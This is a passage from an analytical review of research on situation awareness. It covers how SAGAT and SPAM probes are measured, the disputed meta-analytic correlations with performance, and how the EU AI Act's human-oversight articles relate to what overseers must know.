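In a second experiment, Çak recorded the eye movements of ten expert pilots as they watched videos of cockpit displays and tried to do tasks such as working out the wind or spotting a failed instrument. The more experienced pilots looked at each point more briefly. He found no relation between eye movements and working memory, inhibition or divided attention, but with only ten pilots, split into two groups, he could have detected only a very large one.

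Newer tests of attention are stronger competitors to tests of situation awareness. Burgoyne and Engle (2025) tested military trainees' attention control, which is roughly the ability to concentrate and resist distraction. Among student air traffic controllers, attention control uniquely accounted for 9.1 percent of the variation in grades, compared with 5.2 percent for the general test that the US armed forces use to select recruits. Among student naval aviators, the additional prediction was small and not significant. Grades don't directly measure how well controllers keep aircraft apart, but the results for controllers show that researchers can improve a prediction in this field without asking anyone about a traffic scene. To show that a situation awareness test measures more than attention, researchers would need to show that it adds to the predictions from tests like these.

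Workload is easier to separate from awareness in principle, because workload is how much a task demands of someone and awareness is what she knows. Two air traffic controllers may perform equally well even though one is overstretched but knows exactly where every aircraft is, while the other is relaxed but hasn't noticed that an aircraft is climbing. Reducing the number of aircraft would help the overstretched controller, but the relaxed one needs to find out about the climb. In practice, SPAM and SART scores reflect both workload and awareness.

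### Expertise

Defenders of situation awareness find expertise the hardest rival to separate from it, because in Endsley's account comprehension and projection depend heavily on long-term knowledge. In Çak's experiment, pilots' experience correlated 0.46 with freeze-probe scores and 0.59 with faster real-time answers. He measured experience only as hours in the simulators he used for the experiment, so part of the experienced pilots' advantage may have come from knowing where the instruments were.

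Research on chess suggests how expertise might work. After seeing a position from a real game for a few seconds, strong players can put most of the pieces back in the right places, while beginners can replace only a few. Most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Strong players have less to remember because they recognize familiar patterns, not because they have better memories in general. The psychologist Neil Charness found in 1976 that skilled players' memory for positions also resists interference from other tasks, which would be surprising if they were holding the position only in working memory.

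Doane (2003) borrowed this approach in *New Measure of Complex Cognitive Abilities* to study pilots, including 52 US Navy students and instructors. Each pilot studied pictures of two cockpits for 40 seconds, counted backwards in threes, and then tried to recall the instruments. In some trials, the second cockpit showed what would happen to the first aircraft a few seconds after the pilot moved the controls. In others, the cockpits were unrelated and their readings made no sense together. The counting was meant to occupy working memory, so that pilots would have to rely on long-term working memory, an expert's skill at storing new information in long-term memory so that it can be retrieved quickly.

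Experts recalled the meaningful cockpits better than novices did, as in chess. But they did no better on an ordinary working-memory test, and scores on the two tests were uncorrelated. Working memory predicted novices' mistakes in choosing control movements, while long-term working memory predicted how well experts did on the awareness task. Asking how much of situation awareness is memory is therefore misleading without specifying the person's level of expertise and the type of memory.

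The result for experts is weaker evidence against situation awareness as a separate construct than it seems. In Doane's test of long-term working memory, pilots recall instrument readings after the display has gone, which is very close to the task in a freeze probe. A critic could say that awareness is just this memory skill under another name, but Endsley could equally say that Doane had built another awareness test and shown that it agreed with the first.

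Expertise can't include the present state of the traffic. A controller with 20 years' experience who takes over a sector without a handover has almost no situation awareness, despite her expertise. A two-minute briefing gives her a good deal of awareness without changing her expertise.

### Adding awareness to a battery of tests

Francis Durso, who had introduced SPAM, and two colleagues tried to predict three measures of performance on the Air Traffic Scenarios Test, a simplified simulation that the American aviation authority used in selecting controllers (Durso, Bleckley and Dattel, 2006, *Does situation awareness add to the validity of cognitive tests?*). They first used a large set of tests covering intelligence, working memory, spatial memory, cognitive style and personality, along with demographic information. They then added awareness scores to see whether the prediction improved.

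| How they asked the questions | Effect on prediction |
|---|---|
| While the task was running (SPAM) | Improved it |
| Off line, away from the running task | No improvement for two of the three performance measures, and 2 percent for the third |

This is probably the best evidence against the view that "situation awareness" is a redundant name. The battery was broad, and awareness was entered last, after any variation it shared with the other tests had already been attributed to them. The questions were also the same in both conditions, so easier or more relevant questions can't explain the difference.

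The gain of 2 percent counts against off-line questioning, the approach that SAGAT uses. It is smaller than the gain from adding a second version of the same memory test in the invented example. The gain is probably small because off-line answers and memory tests partly measure the same thing. If off-line answers depend on memory as heavily as they did among Çak's pilots, they can add little to a battery that already includes memory tests.

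Response times in SPAM may predict performance better than intelligence tests do for either of two reasons. One is that knowing the traffic, or where to find it on the screen, helps people control it. The other is that people who answer quickly have attention to spare because they are already coping well, in which case response time would itself be a measure of performance. Durso's method allows a check because it separately records how long people take to accept a question, which researchers use as a sign of workload. If the time taken to answer still improved the prediction after researchers accounted for the time taken to accept, spare attention would be a less convincing explanation.

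Strybel, Vu and colleagues got better results from freeze probes. In a simulated approach to Dallas/Fort Worth airport, both the speed of SPAM answers and the accuracy of SAGAT answers predicted how much pilots' airspeed varied. But this shows only that the scores are related to performance. To show that the scores predict anything that memory and attention tests don't, Strybel and colleagues would have needed to give the same pilots those tests first.

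Durso has a stake in SPAM, just as Endsley has in SAGAT, so it would help if researchers with no stake in either method repeated the study. They should include modern tests of attention control and enough people to distinguish a gain of 2 points from one of 5. Since the simulation was part of a selection battery, they should also test working controllers, whose long-term knowledge may matter more than their scores on general tests.

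### Differences between people and changes within them

Most of these studies compare people with each other, which is a limited way to test a concept meant to describe a changing state. If 40 people each drink three glasses of wine, body weight will explain much of the difference in their blood alcohol, but only because everyone drank the same amount. Blood alcohol is still different from body weight, and nobody could use weight to work out which drivers had been drinking.

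The pilots in Çak's study likewise all flew the same scenario. Their memory scores may explain most of the difference in awareness between them on that flight without explaining any change in one pilot's awareness after someone fixes a confusing display, because that pilot's working-memory capacity stays much the same.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies from 2000 to 2024, provides some evidence that circumstances matter a great deal. Of the seven influences it covers, the type of task had the strongest association with awareness. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that awareness scores are just ability scores. It isn't decisive, because testers write different questions for each task, and some sets of questions are bound to be harder than others. A researcher could avoid this problem by measuring the same operators several times on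 the same task with different displays, and checking whether each person performs better when they know more. Stable abilities couldn't explain such a pattern, although tiredness or practice might.

### Two hard cases

If awareness is distinct from skill, each should sometimes occur without the other.

An expert air traffic controller might give two aircraft the right instructions but be unable to report either one's altitude when the experimenter pauses the simulation. He may have forgotten the altitudes because he had solved the problem and no longer needed them. He may have read them off the screen without memorizing them. Or he may have acted from habit, because those flights get the same instructions every afternoon.

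The experimenter can test for habit by making one aircraft climb unusually slowly, so that the usual instruction would be wrong. If the controller gives it anyway, he didn't know what was happening and had been right before only because the traffic was ordinary. If he changes the instruction but still can't answer questions about the aircraft in either format, something he can't report is guiding him. Endsley's definition might still cover it, but her test wouldn't detect it. Defenders can't reply that he must have been aware because he acted correctly. That would be the circular reasoning Flach objected to, applied to success instead of failure.

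The opposite case is a trainee who answers every question correctly, including the one about which two aircraft will come too close, and then gives an instruction that makes things worse. Wickens's distinction between awareness and choice easily explains this case, because the trainee knew what was going on but didn't know what to do about it.

But it isn't always clear where knowing what is going on ends and choosing what to do begins. Suppose she told a heavily loaded aircraft to climb out of the way, without realizing that it couldn't climb fast enough. This could be a poor choice or a failure to comprehend the situation, since comprehension means understanding what the facts imply for her goals. If comprehension includes everything an expert understands about what each aircraft can do, it includes much of expertise, and the trainee was never fully aware. Doane's awareness task also involved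 choosing an action. Her pilots had to choose the control movements that would get the aircraft to a given height, heading and speed, and working memory predicted novices' errors in this choice. On Wickens's distinction, that is a finding about choosing an action.

Testers can settle the boundary between awareness and choice only by writing it down before they start. For example, they might count "aircraft D is too heavy to climb quickly" as awareness and "turn aircraft D left instead" as choice.

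### A separate thing, a composite or a redundant name

The view that the term is redundant is strongest for freeze probes used to rank people. In the available studies, scores on these probes overlap heavily with working memory in one group of professional pilots, and the same questions asked off line add little or nothing to a good set of ability tests. An airline choosing between applicants would probably learn as much from cheaper tests of memory and attention. The view is weak as a claim about the concept itself, because a person's abilities don't include knowledge of today's traffic.

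To show that situation awareness is a separate construct from the processes behind it, researchers would need to find that it predicts something even after accounting for where people looked, what they remembered and what they already knew. Durso's result for SPAM is some evidence of this, but general ability tests don't record what a controller looked at during a particular run.

The evidence best fits the view that situation awareness is a composite, a body of knowledge that familiar processes produce together. Gonzalez, Endsley and colleagues described it similarly, writing that its complexity arises from several individual abilities, including learning, working memory and perception. A composite can still be worth measuring. A complete record of what a controller had seen, remembered and inferred over the past ten minutes could make the measurement unnecessary, but nobody has one, so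 asking her about the situation is a reasonable substitute.

Defenders who treat situation awareness as a composite have no reason to expect the same mixture of processes in everyone, and the memory studies suggest that novices and experts reach their answers in different ways. Two pilots who both score 70 percent may therefore need different training, and a display that places less demand on working memory may help beginners much more than experts.

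## Whether measured situation awareness predicts performance

People who pay for awareness tests usually expect operators who know more to perform better. A navy that chooses a sonar display because it raised SAGAT scores hopes for fewer collisions. If the scores hardly predict how well crews perform, they may still measure what crews know, but they are a poor reason to buy the display.

Researchers have correlated situation awareness scores with performance hundreds of times, but they disagree about how to combine the results. Endsley calculated an average correlation of about 0.46, while her critics calculated 0.29 from largely the same papers.

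### An average of the successes

Endsley's estimate comes from the meta-analysis, published online in 2019, in which she also compared the sensitivity of SAGAT and SPAM. She concluded that the two techniques predict performance equally well, with mean correlations of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Questions that testers asked at the end of a run had a higher correlation with performance, 0.53. Psychologists conventionally call a correlation of 0.30 medium and 0.50 large, so SAGAT and SPAM fall between medium and large, and the end-of-run questions are in the large range.

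Bakdash and colleagues examined how Endsley had obtained these figures. She gave each awareness measure in a paper a predictiveness score of 1 if at least one of its correlations with performance was positive and statistically significant, 0.5 if at least one came close to significance, and 0 if none did. To find the size of the relation, she averaged only the significant and nearly significant correlations.

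Suppose a paper with 24 participants reports correlations of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.45 between SAGAT scores and three measures of performance. Their average is 0.23, but under Endsley's rules the paper gets the full score of 1 and contributes a correlation of 0.45. A paper with ten correlations could get the full score even if nine of them were close to zero.

Endsley's reason was that "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures". That is true, and a good meta-analysis might well leave out irrelevant pairings. But she used the results to decide which pairings were relevant, so a non-significant correlation could not count against the construct.

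The rule also keeps small correlations out of the average. With 24 participants, the median in these papers, a correlation must be at least about 0.27 to come close to significance by Endsley's standard. The table shows the effect if every study has 24 participants and every paper reports three independent results. The percentages in the middle row come from Bakdash and colleagues, and the other figures are rough calculations on the same assumptions.

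| True correlation | Chance that one result is significant | Chance that at least one of three is significant | Average of the results that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14% | 0.36 |
| 0.29 | 41% | 79% | 0.42 |
| 0.46 | 75% | 98% | 0.50 |

If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test misses it 59 percent of the time. Three independent tests would all miss it about 21 percent of the time (0.59 × 0.59 × 0.59), so the chance of at least one success, and therefore a full score, would be 79 percent. The three tests in a real paper use the same participants and are seldom independent, so the true chance is between 41 and 79 percent.

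The last column weakens the evidence more. Even if awareness had nothing to do with performance, the results that passed the filter would have an average correlation of about 0.36. The filtered average of 0.46 is therefore weak evidence of how strong the relation is.

Endsley reports that 89 percent of studies with objective measures found them predictive. If no relation existed, at least one of three tests would succeed only 14 percent of the time, so the true correlation is above zero unless researchers hid a great many failures. Bakdash and colleagues therefore went slightly too far in concluding that the predictiveness score "has no statistical value". But the score is a poor guide to whether the relation is modest or strong. With a true correlation of 0.29 and four independent tests in each paper, the expected success rate would be 88 percent, almost exactly what Endsley found.

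### All the reported results

Bakdash and colleagues then averaged all 241 correlations they found in 38 of the 46 papers on Endsley's list, including 124 that were not significant by her standard. The mean was 0.29. Using a statistical model, they estimated that 92 percent of the effects were smaller than the filtered average of 0.46.

The average correlation of 0.29 is probably too high as well. In 14 of the papers, researchers tested a relation between awareness and performance but reported no figure for it, or wrote only that it was not significant. Bakdash and colleagues counted 139 of these "ghost results" and could not include them in the average. If the missing correlations averaged 0.10, including them would lower the overall average to roughly 0.22.

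Ten of the papers, with 79 correlations in total, had also treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. One had 10 participants but analysed its correlation of 0.32 as if there were 54, which made the result look statistically significant. With 10 people, a correlation that size could easily be due to chance. Bakdash and colleagues kept these papers in their analysis so that its average would be comparable with Endsley's, although they thought the papers' results were generally uninterpretable.

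The recalculation is a good test of how filtering affected Endsley's figures, but a weaker estimate of the true correlation, because it uses her choice of papers and doesn't correct for unpublished studies.

### The mean and the range

*The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2022) gives a better estimate, based on a fresh search of the literature. It covers 678 correlations from 77 papers and ten measures of awareness. The mean correlation between measured awareness and performance was 0.26. A 2020 draft by Bakdash and colleagues had a mean of 0.24, from 492 correlations in about half as many papers, so the estimate changed little as the data grew.

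None of the ten measures had a mean correlation with performance much above medium size, so using only the best measure, instead of pooling all ten, would not have reproduced the large correlations in Endsley's analysis.

Squaring 0.26 gives about 0.07, so awareness scores account for about 7 percent of the variation in performance. The percentage makes the relation sound more trivial than it is. The last column of the table gives the chance that an operator with above-average awareness also performs above average, if both sets of scores follow a bell curve. With no relation, that chance would be 50 percent.

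| Correlation | Variation in performance accounted for | Chance of above-average performance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 2% | 45% |
| 0.26 | 7% | 58% |
| 0.46 | 21% | 65% |
| 0.60 | 36% | 70% |

An air force that trains thousands of people could use a difference between 58 and 42 percent, but a team testing one new display could not, because it would need about 114 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26. Few teams test that many people, and their small samples also help explain why individual studies contradict each other so often.

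The first and last rows of the table are the ends of the range that Bakdash and colleagues (2022) give for individual effects, −0.15 to 0.60. The range describes how much the correlation itself varies across tasks, measures and groups of operators, after allowing for chance, so it differs from a margin of error around the mean, which more data would shrink. If true correlations follow a bell curve, roughly one in ten is zero or negative, and roughly one in seven is 0.46 or higher.

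For anyone who plans to use an awareness score in a new setting, the range of correlations across settings matters more than the mean. The tester's control room will have its own correlation between awareness and performance, and before she collects any data she can say only that it probably lies somewhere between slightly negative and strongly positive. She could estimate it better if researchers knew why the relation is strong in some settings and absent in others, but Bakdash and colleagues could not explain most of the variation. The evidence that awareness makes good performance more likely on average is much stronger than the evidence that a new display will improve performance in a particular control room if it raised awareness scores there.

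Bakdash and colleagues suggested that major theories of situation awareness may need revising, and that interventions which improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. Their results are a serious problem for the claim that awareness is fundamental to performance, but less of a problem for the weaker claim that it helps, since the mean is clearly above zero.

### Later estimates

In *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, a meta-analysis of 87 studies, Yuan, Zhao and Jia (2026) found that awareness was most strongly associated with the type of task. They describe the relation between awareness and performance as moderate and positive, whereas Bakdash and colleagues call it weak.

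Bakdash and Endsley may be describing similar correlations. People use "moderate" for correlations from about 0.25 to 0.45, which would cover Bakdash's figure and, at a stretch, Endsley's. Much of the difference in tone probably comes from what each team compared the result with. A correlation of 0.26 is ordinary for psychology, but it is disappointing if a theory treats awareness as a critical cause of good performance.

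Yuan and colleagues also had less evidence about performance than the 2022 analysis, which used 678 effect sizes. They used 265, and some of those concern seven influences on awareness rather than its relation to performance. They found six factors that accounted for some of the variation in how awareness relates to its influences, but this doesn't explain why its relation to performance varies so much, which is what a designer would most like to know.

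In 2025, Endsley and Sasangohar repeated the 89 percent figure and the mean correlation of 0.46, and said de Winter and Eisma had ignored this evidence. Endsley and Sasangohar's objection about matching aspects of awareness to aspects of performance doesn't answer the criticism that the 0.46 is an average of results selected for being significant. Until somebody answers that criticism, the 0.46 should not be quoted as the typical correlation.

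### Why the correlation might be modest

Defenders can accept 0.26 and still argue that it understates how much awareness matters. They have several explanations for this, most of which researchers could test.

Noisy tests weaken correlations. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025), for instance, researchers measured each level of awareness with only six yes-or-no questions per trial, and acknowledged that the two-choice format had probably made the measure noisier. A participant who knows three of the answers and guesses the other three will get 4.5 right on average, but her score will have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points from luck alone. The researchers smoothed the scores with a moving average rather than ask more questions, because a longer test would have depended more on long-term memory.

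Psychologists estimate what a correlation would be with perfectly reliable tests by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If the awareness test had a reliability of 0.60 and the performance score 0.80, that square root would be about 0.69, and the observed correlation of 0.26 would rise to about 0.38. Awareness would then account for about 14 percent of the variation in performance, up from about 7 percent.

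If reliability were 0.373, the lowest value found for nursing students' SAGAT scores, the corrected correlation would be about 0.48. Low reliability could therefore, in principle, explain the whole gap between Bakdash's figure and Endsley's. But this defence is awkward for anyone who recommends SAGAT, because it works only if the tests are very unreliable.

The correction also addresses only a theoretical question, how strongly awareness itself correlates with performance. In practice, a tester has only the scores, which still correlate with performance at 0.26. The correction can't explain the negative correlations either, because dividing a negative number by a positive one leaves it negative. Researchers could test the explanation by checking whether studies with longer tests find stronger correlations, but the difference would probably be small. Doubling the number of questions would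 raise a reliability of 0.60 to 0.75, but would raise the correlation only from 0.26 to about 0.29.

Endsley's preferred explanation is that many of the 678 correlations pair people's knowledge with their performance on tasks to which that knowledge has little relevance. The 2020 figures allow a rough check of this explanation.

Suppose relevant pairings have a true correlation of 0.46 and irrelevant ones have a true correlation of zero. About 63 percent of the pairings would have to be relevant to produce the mean of 0.29 in Endsley's papers. If every paper contained this mixture, the true correlations within a paper would have a standard deviation of about 0.22. Bakdash and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of only 0.11 within papers and 0.21 between them.

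This counts against the idea that each study measured a mix of relevant and irrelevant things. Some teams may still have chosen relevant measures throughout while others consistently chose badly. The ghost results may also make the papers look more uniform than they were, since leaving out low correlations would hide much of the variation within a paper.

Defenders could properly test the appeal to relevance without running new experiments, because Bakdash and colleagues published their data. People who know the tasks could mark each pairing as relevant or irrelevant without seeing the correlations. If the correlations averaged 0.45 for the relevant pairings and 0.05 for the others, Endsley would be right, and testers would also learn which questions to ask. If both groups averaged about 0.26, the appeal to relevance would fail.

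Awareness may also predict performance weakly because people can understand a situation and still decide badly, and good decisions can still lead to bad outcomes. If awareness correlates 0.50 with decision quality, decision quality correlates 0.50 with the outcome, and awareness is related to the outcome only through decision quality, then awareness will correlate 0.25 with the outcome. Researchers can test this explanation by scoring decisions separately, for example by asking expert controllers to rate each instruction before anyone knows how the run ended. If the explanation is right, awareness should predict the ratings much better than the outcomes.

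Luck also weakens the relation between measured situation awareness and performance, by making performance scores less reliable. But the worked correction, which raised the correlation to 0.38, already allowed for a reliability of 0.80, so defenders cannot raise it again to account for luck.

A correlation also measures only how well a straight line fits. *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, 2021) reported a curved relation between a team's awareness and its performance. Such a curve could arise if knowledge matters a great deal up to some point and very little after it. A fighter pilot who doesn't know about an approaching missile is in danger, but once he knows where it is, knowing its position more exactly may not help him much. If everyone in a study is a competent professional above that point, the correlation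 could be close to zero even though ignorance would be fatal.

Such a curve would support the construct but count against treating every gain in awareness as a gain in safety. Researchers can easily look for it by plotting the scores, as long as they include some operators who know very little. They should say in advance what shape they expect, since a sufficiently flexible curve will fit almost any set of points.

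### Tracking submarines

A single well-designed study can show more about when awareness predicts performance than another average across studies. In *Situation Awareness Measures for Simulated Submarine Track Management* (Loft et al., 2015), participants used a tactical display and a sonar display to track how other vessels moved relative to the submarine and to landmarks. Some answered SPAM questions and others SAGAT questions, and all rated their own awareness and workload.

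SAGAT and SPAM scores both predicted performance even after Loft and colleagues had allowed for the self-ratings, which makes it less likely that the probes were only measuring how busy people felt. Only SAGAT scores predicted performance on all three tasks. In Durso's air traffic simulation, however, questions asked during the task had predicted performance best. A tester therefore can't assume that the better probe for one job will be better for another.

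Scores on questions about what the vessels had already done predicted performance better than scores on questions about where they were or what they would do next. This fits slightly awkwardly with Endsley's definition, in which projection is the highest level. But it makes sense for this task, because participants had to judge the vessels by their behaviour over time and so needed to remember their earlier movements.

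The result therefore gives some support to the claim that relevance matters. A researcher could test the claim with a second task in which only the next few seconds count, such as steering through a crowded harbour. If the claim is right, questions about the past should lose their advantage there.

Loft and colleagues controlled for self-ratings but not for ability. Participants with good memories may have answered more questions about past movements and also tracked the vessels better, so the study does less than Durso's to rule out memory as the explanation. It still shows that probe questions can predict performance at a realistic job, though the 2022 average might suggest otherwise.

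### Whether raising awareness raises performance

These correlations don't show whether trying to improve situation awareness also improves performance. That is what designers and trainers most need to know, and there is little direct evidence on it.

Training can raise situation awareness scores. *Educational interventions to enhance situation awareness* (2019), a systematic review, covers 39 studies of training for health professionals, most of which used simulation. In a meta-analysis of the 19 that were trials, simulation-based education improved measured awareness by 0.61 (95 percent confidence interval 0.17 to 1.06). If the unit is the standard deviation, as is usual for such figures, the average trainee would score higher than about 73 percent of people in the comparison groups.

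A gain of 0.61 standard deviations in awareness is respectable, but it may not noticeably benefit patients. If the 0.26 correlation between awareness and performance were entirely causal, this gain should raise performance by about 0.16 standard deviations (0.61 × 0.26), which would move an average nurse from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. A trial would need around 600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an improvement of that size.

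The real benefit could be smaller, because some of the correlation may reflect general ability, which a course on awareness wouldn't change. It could also be larger, because noisy tests weaken the measured correlation of 0.26 and because simulation also teaches other skills, such as giving a drug quickly or calling for help. Any improvement due to those skills would be poor evidence about awareness. Only 4 of the 39 studies tested training aimed specifically at awareness, so the other 35 can't separate its effect from that of everything else the trainees learned.

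Research on automation suggests that the link between raising awareness and raising performance is even more complicated. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argue that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. This is the "lumberjack effect", named for the observation that taller trees fall harder. They attribute the worse performance to a loss of situation awareness.

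In a hypothetical example, one group of operators works manually, scores 80 percent on awareness questions and completes 70 percent of its tasks, whether or not there is a fault elsewhere in the system. A second group relies on automation and scores 60 percent on the questions. It completes 90 percent of its tasks on a normal day but only 50 percent after the automation fails. The group with the lower awareness score therefore performs better on a normal day but worse after a failure.

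A researcher who pools the two groups could therefore find a negative correlation in the first case and a positive one in the second, and a meta-analyst who averages both would get a small correlation with a wide range around it. This may partly explain why the range extends below zero. Unlike most of the defenders' explanations, this one predicts when the correlation should be negative and when it should be positive, so researchers could sort the existing studies by whether the automation was working and see whether the sign changes.

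The lumberjack effect is disputed, because Jamieson and Skraaning failed to find it. Even people who accept it still have to show that lost awareness, rather than lost practice, causes the harm. Endsley and Kiris's experiment did not settle this question either.

The test suggested for that experiment, improving people's understanding while keeping the automation the same, would help here too. If a trial large enough to detect a worthwhile improvement in recovery found that awareness scores rose by half a standard deviation but recovery didn't improve, it would be hard to justify still using those scores to predict who can take over from the automation.

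## What oversight rules for AI require people to be aware of

Some laws now require that people can step in when an AI system goes wrong and can know enough to do so. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, is more detailed than most. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules.

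### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight and is mainly addressed to providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that a provider must enable overseers to do.

AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, uses a smart insulin pump to illustrate the need for oversight. In its example, a fault in the device gives the AI system a wrong blood reading, the system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the patient injects it without a doctor checking it. The last column of the table assumes that a doctor checks the dose.

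| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | Knowledge or power | What it could mean for the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation | Knowledge | Know that the system can't recognize a faulty sensor, and notice a strange jump in the readings |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias) | Knowledge | Know that after months of good doses she may approve the next one without thinking |
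| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowledge | Know whether the figure is a single dose or a daily total |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Power | Prescribe a different dose |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Power | Stop the pump and give insulin another way |

Clause (a) combines several things that human factors researchers try to keep apart. Understanding what a system can and can't do is lasting knowledge, a kind of expertise. Monitoring the system is situation assessment. Only detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which is the purpose of the monitoring, requires situation awareness. A doctor could pass an exam on the pump's limitations and still not know that it is currently malfunctioning.

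Clause (b) requires the overseer to be aware of any tendency she has to defer to the machine. AESIA groups this clause with the two on overriding and stopping the system, because it treats all three as concerning people's awareness of their autonomy over the system. The grouping makes some sense, since a doctor who knows she tends to defer to the machine may be more willing to overrule it. But she can know about the tendency and still have it. Warning people about hindsight bias seems to do little to reduce it, and warnings about automation bias may not work any better.

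The word "remain" also matters. Langer and colleagues imagine an auditor's checklist with an item on whether the overseer has been made aware of her tendency to trust the output too much. A company could tick that box after one training session, but the clause is about whether she is still aware of it months later, when the system has been right several hundred times in a row.

Clauses (d) and (e) concern the power to override or stop the system, but the overseer needs knowledge to use that power well. A doctor who can override any dose has to know which doses to override. Stopping the system isn't always safe, since a patient who depends on an insulin pump can become dangerously ill within hours if nobody replaces the insulin. The provider has to work out beforehand what a safe state is, and the doctor has to know what to do once the pump has reached it.

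In terms of the three levels of situation awareness, detecting an anomaly is mostly perception and interpreting an output is comprehension. Projection plays only a small, indirect part, in that an overseer can't find a system's performance unexpected without some idea of what to expect.

All five clauses of Article 14 are about the AI system or the overseer's relation to it, and none mentions the patient. The patient's condition matters only because the doctor may need to know it to recognize a wrong dose. Article 14 is almost entirely about the machine, which Endsley's definition treats as just one element in the environment.

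The biggest limitation is in the sentence that introduces the list, which requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do these things. In Pew and Billings's terms, this covers attainable awareness, not actual awareness. A provider could comply by displaying the pump's readings clearly, even if the doctor never looks at them.

There is a partial exception for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requires a human judgement about the world, namely whether this is the right person. How much the second check helps depends on whether the two people's mistakes are independent. If each wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only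 4 percent. If they always make the same mistakes, for instance because they are misled by the same blurred photograph, the figure stays at 20 percent. EU or national law can waive the double check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do a great deal of harm.

### Who has to be competent, and from when

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organizations that use high-risk AI systems, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence and training concern knowledge, authority concerns power, and support could concern either, since it might mean a colleague to ask or enough time to look.

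According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often cite an organizational chart as proof that they comply with oversight rules. A chart can show who has authority, but not what that person knows. Even good evidence of the person's competence would not show that they are aware of the present situation.

Deployers must also monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think using it as instructed may present a risk, they have to suspend it and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. This duty falls on the organization, so what the doctor notices has to reach somebody who can suspend the system. Salmon, Walker and Stanton would recognize this exchange of information as a transaction that can fail even when every individual is well informed.

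The two articles require the provider to make it possible for overseers to know what they need to, and the deployer to choose competent overseers. Neither article requires anyone to check what an overseer knows while she is doing the job.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

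| High-risk systems | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Those used in listed areas, such as hiring, credit scoring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Those that are, or are safety components of, certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market when the duties start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged hiring tool from 2026 without ever meeting Article 14.

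The legislators gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. They had required effective oversight before anyone had settled how a company could show that its oversight was effective. Langer and colleagues had warned that without concrete standards almost any arrangement might count as compliant, and that a company could later describe whatever it had done as the best possible option.

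The same amending law softened a more general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff were "AI literate". Now they only have to support the development of literacy, and they don't have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". This limit applies only to the literacy duty, so it shouldn't excuse a deployer who puts an incompetent person in charge of a high-risk system. But it does suggest that legislators are reluctant to hold companies responsible for what a particular employee knows.

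A European standard on human oversight is being drafted. When AESIA revised its guide in December 2025, it expected one standard to cover oversight, logging and transparency. By August 2026 oversight had its own draft, which DIN opened to public comment in Germany until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The published abstract describes terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organizations that supply AI systems in any sector. It does not mention a test of overseers, and a standard that has to cover both insulin pumps and exam marking could hardly specify the test questions.

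The European Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. It released draft guidelines in May 2026, but those are about how to tell whether a system is high-risk, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. AESIA's guide, which isn't legally binding, goes a little further and includes "forced error" among its measures for awareness. A company that planted errors to see whether its overseers caught them would learn more than it could from training certificates.

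### Rules on personal data and on weapons

A similar problem arose earlier in data protection law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A bank could try to avoid this rule by having a clerk approve every decision the computer makes.

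Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a person's involvement in a decision counts only if it is meaningful, which means that she has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the phrase "meaningful human involvement" into statute. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, people must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, but the Act doesn't specify what the person involved has to know.

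The 2018 guidelines emphasize knowledge of the individual case, whereas Article 14 emphasizes knowledge of the AI system. A loan officer who follows the guidelines has to look at the applicant's income and debts, but she could arguably comply while knowing very little about how the scoring system works. An officer who follows only Article 14 could understand the scoring system well and know nothing about the applicant except the score. Either officer could miss a mistake that the other would catch. The first might not realize that the system treats a missing payment record as a missed payment, and the second might not realize that the applicant has just moved from abroad and has no record.

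The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Their designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets no fixed standard for "appropriate" and doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

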